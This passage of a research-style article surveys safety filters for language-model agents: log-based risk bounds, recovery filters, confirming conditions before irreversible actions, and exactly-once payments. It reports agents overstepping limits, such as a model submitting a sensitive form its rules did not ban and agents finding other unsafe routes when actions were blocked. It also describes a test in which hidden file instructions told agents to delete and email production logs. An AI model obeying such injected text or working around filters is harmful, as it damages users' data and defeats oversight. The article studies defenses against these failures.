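| Filter | Harm caused by a hostile agent | State–action pairs blocked |
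|---|---|---|
| Treat the logged frequencies as exact | 100% | 0% |
| Block actions seen fewer than 10 times | 0% | 80.2% |
| Bayesian estimate | 0% | 8.3% |
| Worst case allowed by the logs | 0% | 4.2% |

The first filter calculated a risk of zero because the logs contained no harmful events. The second is a simple threshold rule. It worked as well as the most sophisticated filter on this task, with the scripted agent succeeding 99% of the time behind either one. It would do worse if the task changed, because it blocks most harmless actions that nobody has needed yet. It also offers no guarantee, because ten uses without harm are only weak evidence that the eleventh will be harmless.

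The researchers also put language models behind the worst-case filter. They used three sizes of Qwen2.5, each at two settings for randomness, plus the scripted agent, for 150 runs each. In 30% of runs on average, a file contained a hidden instruction to delete the production logs and mail them out. When the filter blocked a call, the model could try something else, but the run ended after four refusals in a row. These are the results at the less random setting:

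| Model | Harm without filter | Harm with filter | Success without filter | Success with filter |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 billion parameters | 70.7% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| 3 billion parameters | 78.7% | 0% | 3.3% | 38.7% |
| 7 billion parameters | 20.7% | 0% | 55.3% | 55.3% |

None of the seven agents caused harm in any of the 1,050 runs with the filter. The 3-billion-parameter model also succeeded much more often. It tended to change permissions before getting confirmation, and when the filter blocked the change, it got the confirmation. The smallest model kept proposing the same forbidden call until the run ended.

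Blocking unsafe actions doesn't always help an agent finish its task. *Toward Safe LLM Agents* (Dantas, Nowroozi and colleagues, 2026) reviews a study of agents that handle transactions. In most settings, blocking 94% of unsafe actions left fewer than 5% of tasks completed both safely and correctly. The agents found other unsafe routes to their goals. Baheri and Wei's method considers whole sequences of actions, so it should close off these routes, but only those its facts can describe.

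### What the facts leave out

The guarantee assumes that, given the current facts and the next action, the rest of the history doesn't help predict what happens. If the history can in fact shift the probability of an outcome by one percentage point, the error can raise the bound by as much as ten percentage points over ten calls, which is twice the 5% limit set for the file system.

A statistical test on the logs can detect some missing facts. When Baheri and Wei removed the fact about confirmation, such a test detected that the previous state still affected the outcome in four of seven cases. But the test can't show that the facts are sufficient. For example, if the logged agent always worked on small files, the logs contain no evidence of whether deleting a large one has a different outcome.

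The engineer must also list every possible outcome and every kind of harm. Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) shows that such lists can be incomplete. One model's instructions banned several kinds of action but not submitting forms, and the model submitted a sensitive form on a real website.

The Qwen models were small and are now old, but this matters less than in an ordinary test because the bound already holds even for the most harmful choices. A stronger model can't do worse than the bound within the listed facts and outcomes, but it is more likely to discover something the engineer didn't list.

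### When stopping does harm

The file-system filter also assumes that stopping is always safe. This is plausible for an agent that edits files, but if the inspection robot halted between stops to wait for help, its battery would drain and leave it stranded.

Pandya, Bland and colleagues (2026), in *From Refusal to Recovery*, argue that most safety software for language-model agents has this weakness, because it only detects danger and refuses to act. They propose a filter that also learns how to get out of danger. Let $\ell(s)$ measure how far state $s$ is from failure, with negative values for failures. The filter estimates

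$$V(s) = \max_\pi\ \min_{t \ge 0}\ \ell(s_t)$$

which is the smallest margin that the agent will ever have if it does everything it can to stay safe. The minimum replaces the usual sum of rewards, because a comfortable margin later can't make up for a crash now. When outcomes are certain, the largest safe set consists of the states where $V$ is at least zero. With random outcomes, the researchers' training method averages over what might happen, so a positive value no longer rules out failure.

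In one of their examples, a shopping agent lost its last safe option with two actions left. It had a cart worth $469.89, a budget of $50 and five chances to remove an item before checkout. Refusing to act would have left the cart far over budget. The agent, a small language model called Llama 3.1 8B, first removed items costing $68.50, $23.95 and $14.47. By then it had left the safe set, because even the best choices for the last two removals would have left $50.99 in the cart. The cart finished at $118.98.

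Pandya and colleagues trained a model with 1 billion parameters to act as a filter. It kept the cart within budget in seven of eight cases. Without special training, GPT-4o also did so in seven cases, and Llama models did so in four or five.

Another test applied filters to language models that steered a simulated car moving at constant speed. A filter that could only stop the simulation had the lowest failure rate, but only because stopping counted as avoiding the crash. It didn't help the models reach the goal more often, and a real car can't stop instantly. Adding a recovery policy to that filter made little difference, because the filter had learned to recognize only crashes that were one step away. The new filter had the highest success rate with all three models it protected, because it had learned detection and recovery together.

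However, 18.8% of runs still failed when the learned filter controlled the car throughout, compared with 13.2% for a filter that had access to the car's exact position. The learned filter often overestimated its ability to recover. A learned filter like this can reduce accidents but can't give the guarantee that comes from computing the safe set.

An engineer can combine the two approaches by marking states in which stopping does harm, such as a database locked halfway through an update. The filter then has to keep a route open to a state where stopping is safe, just as the robot keeps enough charge to get home. Blocking every action except stopping no longer guarantees safety, so some starting states may have no acceptable filter.

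### Checking facts before an irreversible action

If an action is harmful only under certain conditions, an agent can also check for those conditions just before it acts. This check needs no probability estimates, unlike the rules for when to ask a human.

*Trustworthy agentic lunar robotics* (Huang, Wei and colleagues, 2026) applies this to repair robots on the Moon whose plans come from a language model. The robot may take a reversible action unless one of the action's conditions is known to be false. It may take an irreversible action only after sensors or mission control have confirmed every condition.

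If the inventory lists a spare part in a certain slot, the robot can try to pick it up without asking, since a mistake wastes only a few seconds. Removing a part from a unit that is still powered permanently damages the connector, so the robot must first ask Earth for permission. In this example, an answer takes 308.5 seconds and Earth sets below the horizon 925 seconds after the start, so the robot has to send the request within the first 616 seconds or give up on that repair.

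The researchers prove that, if its measurements are correct, the robot never takes an irreversible action when a condition required for that action is false, however bad the plan or the inventory records are. In 21,000 simulated missions with correct measurements, it took no hazardous action, while a rule that acted on unconfirmed assumptions took hazardous action in 7% of them. The typical mission took 1.10 times as long as the fastest run of the same mission, compared with 1.50 times under a rule that confirmed the conditions for every action, reversible or not.

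If the robot can't confirm a condition in time, it stops and reports which action it can't take. Huang and colleagues prove that no other policy that acts only on confirmed facts could take that action during the rest of the mission. The proof doesn't show that stopping is harmless, because the power may stay off and the robot may have needed it to survive.

### Sending a payment exactly once

Payments on public ledgers such as Bitcoin are irreversible, and the main danger is often that an agent repeats a correct action. *Safety Invariants for Agents Orchestrating Irreversible State Transitions* (Yin, 2026) describes an agent that swapped 200 dollars' worth of a digital currency, received a false report that the swap had failed, and swapped another 200 dollars' worth.

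Yin's system follows seven rules. The agent must show the exact transfer and get approval before the system creates a signing key, and the approver must have permission for that kind of transfer. Just before signing, the system checks the actual balance and refuses the transfer if the balance is too low, instead of reducing the amount. The remaining four rules prevent duplicates and false reports. The system reports results it can't confirm as uncertain, never reports success without evidence, checks the ledger before retrying, and ignores repeated copies of the same request.

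These rules guarantee that either nothing happens or the approved transfer happens exactly once. The proof assumes that the code is correct, the keys are secure, and the ledger and the servers that report on it can be trusted. The first assumption failed in practice because some programs sent the word "false" as text to mean that the user had not yet approved, and the system interpreted any text as "true". Checking the ledger before a retry isn't enough if the first payment is still on its way, so the agent must first make sure that payment can no longer go through.

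The guarantee doesn't cover whether the approved transfer is what the user wanted. A person can check this at a glance, but an agent working alone is limited only by its permissions. If it misreads "send one" as "send ten" and has permission to make transfers, the system will send ten exactly once. The system also detects repeated requests for only 30 seconds, and it can't undo the first half of a plan if the second half fails.

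Yin tested the system on 60 difficult requests. Claude handled 81.7% correctly with the rules and 10.2% without them. For Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite, the figures were 60.0% and 56.7%. The gap was small mainly because that model usually declined to make transfers even without the rules. The comparison is rough, because the version without rules got only one turn and the scoring counted most refusals as correct. Still, it shows that the measured benefit of a filter depends heavily on how cautious the model already is, even though the filter's guarantee does not depend on the model's caution.

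### Risk over a long series of tasks

A filter that allows a small risk on each task can allow a large risk over many tasks. *Safety Does Not Compose* (Wu, Jia and colleagues, 2026) considers agents that keep finding and carrying out new tasks without supervision. If a defense works 95% of the time and its failures are independent, it will more likely than not have failed at least once by round 14. If failures are also independent in the grid world, its 7.2% bound would allow a 53% chance of harm over ten tasks.

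But failures aren't always independent. In one of their experiments, attacks on an agent with an ordinary defense had succeeded in 2.9% of series after five rounds, 6.2% after ten, and still 6.2% after twenty. An attack that fails once may keep failing for the same reason, so assuming independence can overestimate the risk.

A filter can also discard too much information between tasks. The file-system filter records whether the agent has deleted something, because deleting and then sending data can be harmful. If it cleared that record at the end of each task, an agent could delete in one task and send in the next. Wu and colleagues found that letting a warning fade over time has a similar weakness, because an attacker only needs to wait. Keeping the warning until someone clears it prevents this, but blocks legitimate work that depends on a low risk level in the meantime.

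Their own system keeps a permanent count of suspicious irreversible actions and stops the agent when the count reaches a budget $B$. Suppose the agent can take at most $m$ irreversible actions per round, and a separate checker has at least a probability $\delta_M$ of stopping the agent in any round with a violation that the fixed rules can't detect. The expected number of unauthorized irreversible actions is then at most

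$$B + m - 1 + \frac{m}{\delta_M}$$

however long the agent runs. With $B = 3$, $m = 2$ and $\delta_M = 0.5$, the limit is 8. This could be acceptable for small refunds, but not for deleting a company's only copy of its data.

An owner who wants at most a 1% chance of such a loss over 1,000 tasks can allow a chance of only about 0.001% per task. The owner can rarely confirm from logs that an action is this safe. Baheri and Wei's formula would require about 41 billion recorded uses of a call with two outcomes, and even a simple test of a single action requires about 300,000 uses in a row without harm. The filter therefore has to block any action that could cause the loss, or the owner has to make the loss impossible, for example by keeping a backup that the agent can't reach.
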